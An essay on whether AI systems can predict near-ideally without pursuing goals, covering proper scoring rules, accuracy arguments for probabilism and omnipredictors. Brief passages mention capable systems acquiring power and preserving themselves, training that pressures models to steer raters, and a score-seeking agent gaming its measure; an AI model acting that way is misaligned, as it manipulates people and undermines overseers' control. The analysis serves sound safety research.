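# Can an AI system become a near-ideal predictor without becoming a coherent pursuer of goals?

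## What it means to predict well and to pursue goals consistently

*What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* by Eliezer Yudkowsky defines epistemic rationality as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values. People who work on AI safety would like to know whether a system can have a very high degree of epistemic rationality without instrumental rationality, because much of their worry is about goals. As Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), theoretical arguments suggest that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and acquire power. A system that only predicted would have no such reason, and it would still be very useful to scientists and forecasters.

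Weather forecasting already has systems of this sort. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 takes two successive states of the atmosphere and generates a possible state six hours later, then feeds its output back in and continues for fifteen days. Repeating the process with different random noise produces an ensemble of possible futures, from which a user can estimate probabilities. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) report that they trained the model on records of past weather to lower a single penalty. The penalty grows as the forecasts for each place stray from the weather that followed, and it doesn't depend on what anybody does with a forecast.

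*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre, ECMWF, on land temperatures in 2022. WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better on a standard measure of forecast error three days ahead. Of the record-high temperatures that occurred, 39 to 45% were higher than every forecast in the raw physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. DeepMind's team had used 2022 to guide the model's design, which may make these results look slightly better than they should, but the model also beat GenCast, the best earlier AI model, on 2023 weather. WeatherNext 2 forecasts this well without any preference between a heatwave and a mild day.

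The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a person who wants a gin and tonic more than anything else at that moment. She mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, so she decides to mix its contents with tonic and drink them. Her plan makes sense given what she wants and believes, and her only mistake is about what the bottle contains.

### Credence, utility and an umbrella

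A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A set of credences has *probabilistic coherence* if it obeys the laws of probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person has a credence of 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so the credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.05.

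Coherent credences can still be very wrong about the world. One test is their *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 30% happen about 30% of the time. But if it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated without helping anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A good forecaster also departs from the average when the evidence warrants it. Proper scoring rules reward both qualities. They are penalties whose expected value is lowest when forecasters report their actual credences, and WeatherNext 2 was trained with one.

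So far there is no reason to do anything. That takes preferences, which rank some outcomes above others. A *utility* is a number that records how an outcome stands in someone's preferences, including how large the gaps between outcomes are. The *expected utility* of an act $A$ is the utility of each possible outcome $o$, multiplied by its probability if one does $A$, and summed:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

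An *expected-utility maximizer* always picks the option for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She values staying dry while carrying the umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. Suppose a second walker has the same forecast and ranks the outcomes in the same order, but minds getting wet less. She values the same three outcomes at 4, 2 and 8. Taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it.

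Even a perfect forecast would not settle which walker has the right utilities. But a bad forecast can make a consistent choice turn out badly. If the first walker wrongly puts the chance of rain at 40%, she calculates an expected utility of 6 for leaving the umbrella behind and 5 for taking it, so she leaves it and gets wet more often than she expected.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares generalize the point in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two minds with the same information tend towards the same predictions as they improve, because there is only one reality to check the predictions against. Skill at steering doesn't determine the destination in this way, so two equally skilled generals can be steering towards opposite outcomes.

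### Efficiency relative to an observer

No real system can have perfect credences or make perfect choices. Yudkowsky offers a more usable standard in the Arbital entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, which defines two kinds of efficiency, both relative to you and within a domain. A system has *epistemic efficiency* if you cannot predict the direction of its errors, and *instrumental efficiency* if you cannot find a strategy that serves its preferences better than its own.

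An epistemically efficient system can be wrong. Yudkowsky's example is a superintelligence that estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Its estimate won't be exact, but you should not expect to know that it is 10% too high. Any reasoning that led you to that conclusion would also be available to the system, which would already have corrected its estimate.

The definitions make efficiency relative to an observer and a domain. An ordinary chess player should treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient, and so should conclude that a move that looks silly is better than it looks. Yudkowsky exempts grandmasters with hours to study the position, so the same program could be efficient relative to one observer and not to another. The program's efficiency is also limited to chess.

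The weather ensembles illustrate the epistemic half of the test. Wessel and colleagues found that record heat occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw physics-based ensemble's three-day forecasts implied. Anyone who knows that figure can predict the direction of the ensemble's error, so the ensemble is not efficient about heat records relative to them. The error is harder to remove than to detect, because a standard statistical correction overshot, and records then occurred only 0.72 times as often as the corrected forecasts implied. WeatherNext 2's ratio was about 0.97, which leaves an observer very little to exploit on this question.

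Yudkowsky illustrates epistemic efficiency with a liquid market. Share prices can be badly wrong, but nobody can reliably predict a 10% move in the price of a large American company over the coming month. He says markets have no instrumental analogue, because prices do not directly select among strategies. For example, nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-traded market and get a design for a thorium reactor that no human could improve on. Companies do select strategies, but people have good reason to second-guess them. A share price often jumps when a firm dismisses its chief executive and so corrects a mistake that many traders had recognized for years but had no way to profit from fixing.

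The market is imperfect evidence for goal-free prediction, however, because its accuracy depends on traders who correct wrong prices to make money. The market as a whole has no goals, so it shows that an accurate system need not be an agent, but not that accuracy can arise without any pursuit of goals in the process. WeatherNext 2 is better evidence that it can, although people chose its data and its penalty.

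Efficiency is also a demanding standard. A commenter under the Arbital entry objects that few arguments about superintelligence need it, because a system that outdoes humans in only some respects could cause the same problems. The person who replied concedes that people often assume more efficiency than their conclusions need.

### Four properties that come apart

Coherence concerns how a system's credences or choices fit with one another, so in principle you could check it without looking at the world, whereas efficiency concerns how they compare with the world and with the best you could do yourself. Each has an epistemic and an instrumental form. Probabilistic coherence and the two kinds of efficiency were introduced above. The remaining property is *instrumental coherence*, which means making choices that fit one stable utility function, weighted by the chooser's own probabilities. (Philosophers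 often use the phrase for something narrower, intending the means that one believes necessary to one's ends.) These distinctions matter because writers on AI often slide from one property to another.

With certain starting credences, someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black, could become *less* confident that the next raven will be black without violating the laws of probability or the standard rule for updating on evidence. Their credences would be probabilistically coherent but not epistemically efficient, because any bystander could predict the direction of their errors.

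Conversely, a strong reasoner can be epistemically efficient relative to an observer and still give incoherent answers over time. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives the example of asking a system how probable a certain theorem is, and then how probable it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma suggests a way to prove the theorem, so the second answer may be higher than the first, although two claims together can never be more probable than one of them alone. The system can still be efficient relative to an observer who had not thought of the lemma, because that observer could not have said in advance that the first answer was too low.

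Good information doesn't guarantee consistent choices either. A traveller may know every fare in the San Francisco Bay Area and still prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If she pays $50 for a taxi each time she moves to a city she prefers, after three rides she is back where she started and $150 poorer. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*. The woman with the petrol, by contrast, is instrumentally coherent, because her choice fits her preferences and her credences. But she isn't instrumentally efficient relative to a friend who knows what is in the bottle and can think of a much better way for her to get a gin and tonic.

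A system can even be instrumentally efficient without having any credences if its domain is small enough. A table that lists the best reply to every position in tic-tac-toe plays perfectly and represents no probabilities. This doesn't work outside toy domains, because a system that acts well has to anticipate in some way what its actions will bring about. Competent action therefore requires considerable predictive skill, but whether predictive skill also brings competent action is disputed.

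It would be misleading to call WeatherNext 2 instrumentally incoherent. It does not choose between outcomes, so it has no choices to check against a utility function.

### How developers make the three kinds of system

A *pretrained predictor* is a model trained only to assign probabilities to the next piece of existing data. For a language model, the data are text, split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *gpt oss* documentation mentions trillions of them. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The text already exists, so no prediction can change it. But the text may still influence the model, and Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that a model trained to imitate what people write will also imitate human drives.

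A *tool-like system* returns answers or plans and leaves the choice of action to people or to separate code. Developers typically build one by surrounding a model with a *scaffold*, which is ordinary code that decides when to call the model and what to do with its output. In the "Scientist AI" design that Bengio and colleagues propose, a predictor estimates how probable a statement is. The scaffold also has the predictor estimate whether releasing the answer would cause certain harms, and withholds the answer if the added risk passes a threshold. A different scaffold around a language model, possibly the same one, makes a system that is much more like an agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a user supplies an objective, the model develops a plan, and software carries out the plan automatically and updates it as feedback arrives.

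Developers make a *reinforcement-learned agent* by scoring a model's outputs or the results of its actions, then adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score might come from a human rater or from whether a program passes its tests. Here the effects of the model's behaviour do shape its training, and Bengio and colleagues argue that rewarding outputs for their effect on raters creates pressure towards outputs that steer people. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, so the agent starts with what the predictor learned.

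### The rival theses

On one view, a system that predicts well enough will also pursue goals coherently. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhumanly good prediction requires steering. To predict the physical world, a system sometimes has to develop theories, design experiments, and change course when the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next, and in what order, takes strategy. An Arbital entry adds that strong and general optimization tends to eliminate visibly self-defeating behaviour, such as paying for taxi rides in a circle, so a highly optimized agent should look coherent to us. The entry allows that some designs may be exceptions, such as a system that cannot modify itself and gets its power from running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware.

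On the other view, a system can predict well without pursuing goals, however good its predictions get. Bengio and colleagues distinguish forecasting what agents will do, and what their actions will cause, from being an agent that issues forecasts in order to influence events. They argue that a system can do the former without becoming the latter, provided its training never favours a model for the effects its predictions have once it is deployed. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that the need for experiments shows only that some predictions are out of reach for non-agentic systems. Being able to experiment would improve a weather model's forecasts, but it would not give the model control of the weather.

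Even if that reply is right, a pure predictor might make nearly ideal use of the data it receives and still fall short of a system that collects its own. How much the two views disagree then depends on whether a near-ideal predictor has to collect its own data. It also depends on whether choosing what to compute, which arises even with fixed data, amounts to pursuing a goal in any worrying sense.

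AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that coherence arguments do not imply that advanced AI must be goal-directed, but do suggest some pressure on a system that is already slightly goal-directed to become more so. Developers may also simply choose to build agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that superhuman performance may not strictly require agency, but predicts that the most influential systems will be fully autonomous agents because of economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight. This forecast is about what people will build, so it could come true even if prediction never requires a goal.

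## Why credences should obey probability even without preferences

Someone who has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain today, and also 0.6 that it won't, violates the laws of probability. One objection to her credences is that they will lead her to choose badly, for example by accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. This matters only if she makes choices and cares how they turn out. Another objection is that her credences are further from the truth than they need to be, whether or not it rains. That would be a defect even in a forecaster that never chose anything. So if the argument from accuracy succeeds on its own, the laws of probability can be a standard for a system that has no preferences.

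### Arguments from bets and preferences

The older arguments start from action. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, thought of a degree of belief as roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. Elliott (2019) calls this view preference-centric in *Betting against the Zen Monk*. On this view, someone whose credence in rain is 0.6 will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If her credence in no rain is also 0.6, she will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can therefore sell her both tickets for $1.20 and pay her back only $1, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

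If her credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from her instead. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a milder example, in which a bettor with two credences of 0.51 loses two cents. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that any violation of the laws of probability leaves a bettor open to some Dutch book.

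She could refuse to bet. Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and philosophers still argue about what he meant it to show. On a charitable reading, the bookmaker only illustrates her mistake, which is to value the two tickets at $1.20 when she can see that together they are worth $1. But this is still a mistake about what things are worth to her, so something that valued nothing could not make it.

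In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities without a bookmaker, from a person's preferences among acts whose results depend on how the world turns out. If you would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it doesn't, you presumably think rain is more likely than not. Savage required such preferences to meet certain conditions. For instance, they must rank the acts without circles, and a choice between two acts must not depend on circumstances in which both have the same result. He proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with exactly one set of probabilities and with utilities that are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. Results of this kind are called *representation theorems*.

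Savage's theorem derives credences from preferences, so it cannot be used to criticize a forecaster that has none. If WeatherNext 2 gave a probability of 0.6 to a heatwave and 0.6 to no heatwave, the forecast would plainly be defective, even though the theorem would give no reason to object to it.

### The argument from accuracy

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce set out to explain the defect without mentioning choices. His article, *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, replaces the bookmaker with a measure of how far a set of credences is from the truth. The best-known measure is the *Brier score*. For each proposition, take 1 if it is true or 0 if it is false, subtract the credence, and square the result. Then add up the squares:

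$$B(c,w)=\sum_{X}\bigl(w(X)-c(X)\bigr)^2$$

Here $c(X)$ is the credence in the proposition $X$, and $w(X)$ is 1 if $X$ is true in the possible world $w$ and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and perfect foresight scores 0.

Squaring the errors makes an important difference. Suppose a forecaster's actual credence in rain is $p$, but she announces $x$. By her own lights, her expected penalty for that announcement is

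$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=(x-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Her announcement $x$ does not affect $p(1-p)$, and $(x-p)^2$ is zero only when $x=p$, so she expects the lowest penalty if she announces her actual credence. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a forecaster with a credence of 0.6, who expects a penalty of 0.24 if she is honest and 0.2425 if she announces 0.65. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, and it is *strictly proper* because no other announcement does equally well.

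Some natural measures of error fail this test. If the penalty were the plain distance between the announcement and the truth, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.48 if she announced her actual credence, 0.47 if she announced 0.65, and 0.40 if she claimed to be certain of rain. The logarithmic penalty that developers use to train language models is strictly proper.

If it rains, the person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is still 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, she would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The coherent credences *dominate* the incoherent ones, meaning they score better in every possible case. She can work this out without any evidence about the weather.

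Less obvious violations have the same result. Heavy rain is a kind of rain, so it cannot be more probable than rain. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.95 in heavy rain and 0.55 in rain. By Predd and colleagues' figures, her penalty is 0.205 if heavy rain falls, 1.105 if only light rain falls, and 1.205 if no rain falls. Credences of 0.6 in heavy rain and 0.9 in rain would have given her lower penalties in all three cases (0.17, 0.37 and 1.17, respectively).

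Predd and colleagues proved that such a rival always exists. Their theorem covers any finite list of events and any strictly proper scoring rule that is continuous, meaning that the penalty never jumps when a credence changes slightly. It has two parts:

- For every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that scores better in every possible case.
- For a coherent set of credences, there is no rival that scores at least as well in every possible case.

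De Finetti had already established the link between coherence and dominance for squared errors, so classic versions of both the betting and accuracy arguments come from him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the strongest current versions of the theorem assume only that the overall score is continuous and strictly proper. Richard Pettigrew's *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016) uses the same approach to defend further rules, such as matching one's credence to a known chance.

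### The geometry of dominance

For a single question, the proof can be drawn in a square. Credence in rain runs along one side and credence in no rain along the other, so each pair of credences is a point. The truth is the corner (1, 0) if it rains and the opposite corner (0, 1) if it doesn't. The coherent pairs, which are those that add up to 1, form the line between these two corners. The Brier score is the squared distance from a point to the true corner.

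The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). Moving there reduces the squared distance to each corner from 0.52 to 0.50. By Pythagoras' theorem, this drop equals the square of the distance moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

With more events, the possible worlds become corners of a higher-dimensional cube. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of those corners, a region that mathematicians call their *convex hull*. For scoring rules other than Brier's, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a more general measure, the *Bregman divergence*, for which Pythagoras' theorem still holds as an inequality. Projecting an incoherent forecast onto the hull therefore still brings it closer to every possible truth. (Penalties that can become infinite, like the logarithmic one, take some extra work.)

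No rival forecast dominates a coherent one. Strict propriety guarantees that a coherent forecast has a lower average penalty than any rival when we weight the possible worlds by the forecast's own probabilities. A rival that did at least as well in every world would have an average penalty at least as low, so no such rival can exist.

However, the theorem doesn't show which credences an incoherent forecaster should adopt instead. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson give the example of a trick coin that you know has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. You have a credence of 0.7 in heads, as you should, but 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that dominates yours on the Brier score assigns heads a credence other than 0.7, so adopting one of those pairs would mean ignoring the evidence.

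Evidence about heads is also evidence about tails, which seems to make 0.7 and 0.3 the right credences. But 0.7 and 0.3 do not dominate 0.7 and 0.6. If the coin lands tails, the coherent pair scores 0.98 and the incoherent pair scores 0.65, and lower scores are better. You can learn from dominance that something is wrong with your credences, but you still need the evidence to find out what.

### Learning from evidence

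A predictor also has to revise its credences as data come in. The standard rule is *conditioning*. If you learn that $E$ is true, and nothing more, your new credence in $X$ should be the share of your old credence in $E$ that also belonged to $X$:

$$c_{\text{new}}(X)=\frac{c(X\ \text{and}\ E)}{c(E)}$$

This rule also has a defence based on bets. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) describes the philosopher David Lewis's Dutch book argument against planning to update in any other way. The bookmaker places some bets before the evidence arrives and others afterwards.

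Without appealing to bets, Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalization* that conditioning is the plan with the best expected accuracy, judged by the credences you start with. A baseball example from Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, illustrates this. Alice thinks her team has a 75% chance of winning if Jake pitches and a 25% chance if he doesn't, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that he pitches. Her credence in a win is therefore 0.5, and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she plans to look up the pitcher and move to 0.75 or 0.25, the expected penalty falls to 0.1875. If she plans to overreact and move to 0.9 or 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.21, which is better than ignoring the news but worse than conditioning on it.

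Alice calculates these expectations from her starting credences, so someone who distrusted those credences might not be persuaded. In 2020, Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew gave an argument that doesn't use expectations. They score the starting credences and the updating plan together. If the plan departs from conditioning, some other combination of starting credences and plan has a better total score in every possible world, but no combination does if the plan follows conditioning.

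Both results assume that you will learn for certain which item on a fixed list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true. Evidence often isn't that definite, and philosophers disagree about how to extend the rule to those cases. The arguments also set a standard that no real system can fully meet, because none can work out every logical consequence of its beliefs.

### Accuracy as something to pursue

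An agent that wanted accuracy above all might do odd things to get it. Hilary Greaves illustrated this with a case discussed at length in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017). Emily can see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse nearby. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is $x$, each of the ten will come out to play with probability $1-0.5x$.

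If Emily believes her eyes and sets $x$ to 1, each of the ten children has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence about each is then 0.5, which gives a Brier penalty of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in total. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, she gets a penalty of 1 for that blatant error. But all ten children are then sure to come out, and she can predict this perfectly, so her total penalty is only 1.

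This seems irrational, and Greaves concluded that the pursuit of accuracy can't be what makes credences rational. Konek and Levinstein reply that Emily's act of adopting her credences should be judged by a different standard from the credences themselves. An act is good to the extent that it makes the world fit our desires, and a belief is good to the extent that it fits the world. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a detective who follows a man around a shop and writes down what he buys. If the man picks up margarine instead of the butter on his shopping list, the mistake is in his action, but if the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in her notes.

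If all Emily wants is accuracy, taking the bribe is the best thing she can do. But the credences she ends up with are still bad, because she knows that credences of 1 about all eleven children would be more accurate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other philosophers' responses to a related case. In this case, you have a credence of 0.8 in a claim and 0.1 in its negation. A mind-reader will make the claim true if you keep these incoherent credences, and will make sure you are less accurate if you don't. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the incoherent credences are the only rational ones here, so they think the accuracy argument holds only when your credences don't affect whether the claims are true. Michael Caie and Selim Berker think cases like this are a reason to give up the argument altogether.

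Konek and Levinstein's distinction is the useful one for AI. Emily's case is a warning about building an agent that *wants* a good score, because such an agent may find ways to get one other than seeing the world as it is. Her case is not a problem for people who score forecasts of events the forecasts cannot alter, such as last year's weather. Forecasts that alter events need separate treatment.

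### Belief without desire

A more radical objection is that something without preferences has no credences. According to *interpretivism*, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that an observer can best make sense of by attributing both to you. An observer who sees you pick up an umbrella can conclude that you expect rain only by assuming that you want to stay dry. Functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, often hold a similar view. In Levinstein's summary, beliefs make sense only insofar as they interact with desires to produce action.

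Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are a well-known challenge to this way of thinking. These imaginary creatures are rooted to one spot and have no disposition to act, but they have thoughts and feelings and take a great interest in the weather. If such creatures are possible, believing that it will rain doesn't require any tendency to act on that belief.

The Weather Watchers do have desires, however, since they can hope for sunshine. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story is a successful counterexample to the idea that wanting something is a disposition to act. So the story gives a case of belief and desire without action, but not of belief without desire.

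A better example comes from *What are degrees of belief?*, in which Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek criticize accounts of credence based on bets or preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences. It seems that he could still be 80% confident of rain, but no bet would reveal this, because he doesn't care whether he wins.

Elliott defends the preference-centred approach against such cases. One possible defence is that the monk's state counts as confidence in rain because it would guide his choices if he came to want something. But on that account a predictor might have credences too, because its forecast would guide the choices of anyone who combined it with a goal. The desires that make the forecast a credence could then be hypothetical or belong to other people.

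Strawson himself does not support the case for machine belief, because he holds in *Mental Reality* that only beings capable of experience have mental properties of any kind. He describes a device that sorts shapes by letting them drop through a round hole or a square hole, and he thinks we need not credit it with a mental ability. He would say the same of a far more sophisticated machine if it had no experience, although he admits that he is offering an intuition and not an argument.

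The accuracy theorem holds whichever view of belief is right. Predd and colleagues define a forecast as any list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each event. If the list is incoherent, some coherent list is closer to the truth in every possible case, no matter what produced the numbers. If a weather model has no beliefs, it may be odd to say that it *should* be coherent, but the people who build and rely on it still have a reason to want it to be.

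### Whether a scoring rule is a utility function in disguise

One may still suspect that the accuracy argument relies on preferences. Philosophers call the field "epistemic utility theory", and its arguments combine a measure of value with a rule from decision theory, such as never choosing a dominated option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Christopher Meacham worries that some of these rules are not purely about truth.

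The choice of scoring rule also matters. With plain distance instead of squared distance, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 get the same total penalty as credences of 0.5 and 0.5, which is 1 whatever the weather. The incoherent forecaster would then have no reason to change them. Levinstein shows that plain distance can even favour incoherence. Suppose someone is about to draw one ball at random from an urn that contains a red, a green and a blue ball. A credence of 1/3 in each colour is off by 4/3 in total, while a credence of 0 in each is off by only 1, even though one of the colours is certain to come up.

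These verdicts are absurd, but Levinstein doubts that a concern for truth is enough to justify requiring strictly proper rules. Joyce defends them by arguing that any coherent set of credences could be the uniquely right response to some body of evidence. An improper rule would sometimes permit you to abandon those credences when you had learned nothing new. Hájek has criticized this defence, and Pettigrew has supported it.

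The critics are right that the argument needs a standard of accuracy and that someone has to choose it. But the forecaster need not be the one who applies it. A surveyor can show that one map matches the coastline more closely than another, even though maps have no preferences. Likewise, training WeatherNext 2 to reduce a penalty does not necessarily make it prefer low penalties.

### The many users behind a proper score

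The statistician Mark Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that a proper score is an average of the losses that many different decision-makers would suffer if they relied on the forecast. This result makes it possible to say exactly what preferences a proper score reflects. Levinstein builds up to it using decisions about umbrellas, and a similar example with two walkers illustrates it.

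A cautious walker takes an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 20%, and a relaxed walker takes one if it is above 50%. Each threshold reflects how much the walker minds getting soaked compared with carrying an umbrella on a dry day. The relaxed walker minds both equally, while the cautious walker minds getting soaked four times as much. If we scale each walker's two losses to add up to 1, a walker with threshold $q$ loses $q$ by carrying an umbrella needlessly and $1-q$ by getting soaked.

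Both walkers read a forecast of 30%, so only the cautious walker takes an umbrella. If it rains, the relaxed walker loses 0.5 and the cautious walker loses nothing. If it stays dry, the cautious walker loses 0.2 and the relaxed walker loses nothing. Now suppose that 30% is what the forecaster really thinks, and compare the effects of announcing something else:

| Forecast announced | Who takes an umbrella | Average loss if it rains | Average loss if it stays dry | Expected average loss |
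|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Neither | 0.65 | 0 | 0.195 |
| 30% | The cautious walker | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.145 |
| 60% | Both | 0 | 0.35 | 0.245 |

The honest forecast has the lowest expected loss, so the walkers' average loss is itself a proper scoring rule. It isn't strictly proper, because 25% or 45% would have led both walkers to the same decisions. But if there might be a user at any threshold between 0 and 1, every dishonest forecast risks misleading somebody, and the rule becomes strictly proper. For a forecast $x$, the general formulas are

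$$\text{penalty if it rains}=\int_x^1 (1-q)\,m(q)\,dq \qquad \text{penalty if it doesn't}=\int_0^x q\,m(q)\,dq$$

The weight $m(q)$ depends on how likely users with threshold $q$ are and how much they have at stake. With a few uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event corresponds to a choice of weights. Equal weights for all thresholds give penalties of $(1-x)^2/2$ and $x^2/2$, which are half the Brier score. The logarithmic score comes from a weight of $1/(q(1-q))$, which is much larger for thresholds near 0 and 1. Levinstein gives the example of insurance against a house fire, where the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance matters a good deal.

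The suspicion about hidden utilities is therefore partly right. You can build a proper score from utilities, but they belong to a population of possible users who want different things, and any user might disagree with the average about what to do. A forecaster can score well without sharing any of the users' preferences.

The weights do matter when a forecaster has to choose which mistakes to make. Levinstein imagines that Alice can either look up the pitcher or consult a source that has a 20% chance of telling her the result of the game and otherwise tells her nothing. Looking up the pitcher is better on the Brier score, with an expected penalty of 0.1875 against 0.2. The other source is slightly better on the logarithmic score, at about 0.55 against 0.56. Similarly, changing the penalty could reverse the ranking of two imperfect models, so developers' views about which decisions matter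 can influence the errors a model makes. But the best possible forecast from a given body of evidence is the same under every strictly proper rule, so anyone's purposes can affect a predictor's forecasts less as it gets closer to that ideal.

### Learning one predictor for many goals

Researchers in learning theory have asked whether an algorithm can find a forecast like this from data. Usually, a developer picks a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each combination of outcome and action, and trains a model to make that penalty small. In *Omnipredictors* (2021), Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues proposed training a single predictor first and letting a user choose the loss function later, without looking at the data again.

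Suppose $x$ is what we know about a case, $y$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether the event happens, and $f(x)$ is the predicted probability. An *omnipredictor* for a family of loss functions $\mathcal{L}$ and a set of benchmark rules $\mathcal{C}$ satisfies the following condition for every loss $\ell$ in the family:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(y,\,k_\ell(f(x))\bigr)\bigr]\;\le\;\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(y,c(x)\bigr)\bigr]+\varepsilon$$

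The function $k_\ell$ converts a probability into an action. It depends on the loss but is usually simple. As *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) explains, a user who wants to minimize squared error reports the probability, while a user who wants to minimize absolute error answers 1 if the probability is above one half and 0 if it isn't. The cautious walker's $k_\ell$ is the rule "take an umbrella above 20%". The condition requires that users who act this way do almost as well as they would with the best benchmark rule for their own loss, even though nobody knew that loss during training.

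The true probabilities would satisfy the condition for every loss and every set of benchmarks. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains that this is because any loss has a best action at each probability, so someone who knows the true probability in each case can always take that action. However, no algorithm can recover the true probabilities exactly from a limited sample.

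Gopalan and colleagues proved that it doesn't need to. An efficient algorithm can learn an omnipredictor for the broad family of *convex, Lipschitz* losses, as long as the benchmark rules meet a basic condition of learnability. Roughly, these losses never change abruptly, and a compromise between two actions never has a greater loss than their average loss.

Their method relies on *multicalibration*, or calibration on many overlapping groups of cases at once. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes that the definition of multicalibration doesn't refer to minimizing a loss. So a training procedure can aim only to make probabilities agree with frequencies and still produce a predictor that serves users with very different goals. Later researchers have looked for more efficient methods and for ways to cover more kinds of loss.

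An omnipredictor's guarantee holds only relative to a fixed set of benchmark rules, which may all be poor, and it covers only decisions that depend on the event being predicted. It also assumes that the user's action doesn't change the outcome, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains.

Within those limits, the same forecast can be useful for every goal without containing any goal itself. The walkers' preferences are in their thresholds, which they apply after the forecaster has finished. Neither walker could work out the other's threshold from the 30% forecast, and the forecaster doesn't need to know either threshold to get the forecast right.

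## Logical induction as a model of belief without goals

The laws of probability require certainty about every mathematical theorem at once, which no one can achieve. For example, they rule out a credence of 10% that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, even though that seems sensible if you haven't looked it up. If the digit is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible case, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, in the logician's sense that the first claim can't be true while the second is false. A claim can never be less probable than one that implies it, so you would have to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, there is no possible case in which it is, so your credence should be 0.

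The accuracy argument leads to the same conclusion. Only one case is possible, and in that case a credence of 0 or 1, whichever is right, scores better than 0.1. This doesn't help someone who hasn't calculated the digit, because they don't know which is right.

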